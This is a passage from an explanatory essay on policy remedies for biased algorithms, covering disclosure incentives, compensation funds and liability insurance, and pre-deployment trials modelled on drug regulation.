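A more serious problem is that a company that has to report any bias it finds may decide not to look. The manufacturer of the health program might have refused to check the researchers' findings if confirming the bias had obliged it to write to every patient the program had passed over. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by requiring regular tests as well as disclosure, and by lowering fines for organisations that report bias themselves. The people harmed would still need full compensation, since their losses are the same whoever found the bias.

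### Compensation funds and insurance

In 2020 the European Parliament proposed making operators of high-risk AI buy liability insurance. The European Commission left this out of its 2022 liability proposal, which it later withdrew. Another option is a fund that all vendors or users pay into. If hiring tools processed 100 million applications a year, a five-cent levy on each would raise $5 million, enough to pay 2,500 people $2,000 each.

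A fund or an insurer could have paid Rite Aid's customers despite the bankruptcy. It could also pay flat sums without making each person sue, although careful companies would then subsidise careless ones unless the levy each company paid varied with its risk. Insurers could charge more for poorly tested systems, but they have few past claims to base their prices on. If they set prices too high, small firms may abandon useful tools and go back to staff who are no fairer.

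Lack of money has not been the main obstacle in most public schemes. The Dutch childcare scheme has billions of euros and is still struggling to assess its most complicated claims. A fund would face the same delays unless it had good records and simple payment rules.

### Trials before full use

Andrew Tutt's *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017) proposed a federal agency that could keep certain algorithms off the market until trials showed they were safe and effective, as the Food and Drug Administration does for medicines. An organisation can run such a trial without affecting anyone by having the algorithm score real cases while staff decide them as before. It then compares the results by group and, once the outcomes are known, checks how accurate the scores and the staff's decisions were.

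A trial has to be large enough to detect the bias. In the earlier example based on Amsterdam's pilot, a model wrongly flagged 15% of men and about 18% of women. To have an 80% chance of detecting that gap, the city would have needed about 2,000 men and 2,000 women, two and a half times as many applications as its pilot covered. Trials would take much longer for small groups, or for outcomes that take years to appear, such as loan defaults.

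Waiting also harms people if the new system is better than the current one. While a hospital tests an improved program, the old one keeps passing over very ill patients. A regulator could allow a shorter trial when the new system replaces one already known to be worse, and require monitoring afterwards. The case for a full trial is much stronger when a new system would send investigators to people's homes or keep defendants in jail, because a later correction can't undo those harms.

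Trials would be especially useful for job and housing advertisements, because platforms can't use logs and letters to reach people who would have responded to an advertisement if they had seen it. Platforms can run test advertisements and measure who sees them, as Imana and colleagues did from outside the platforms, then correct any bias before anyone misses an opportunity.
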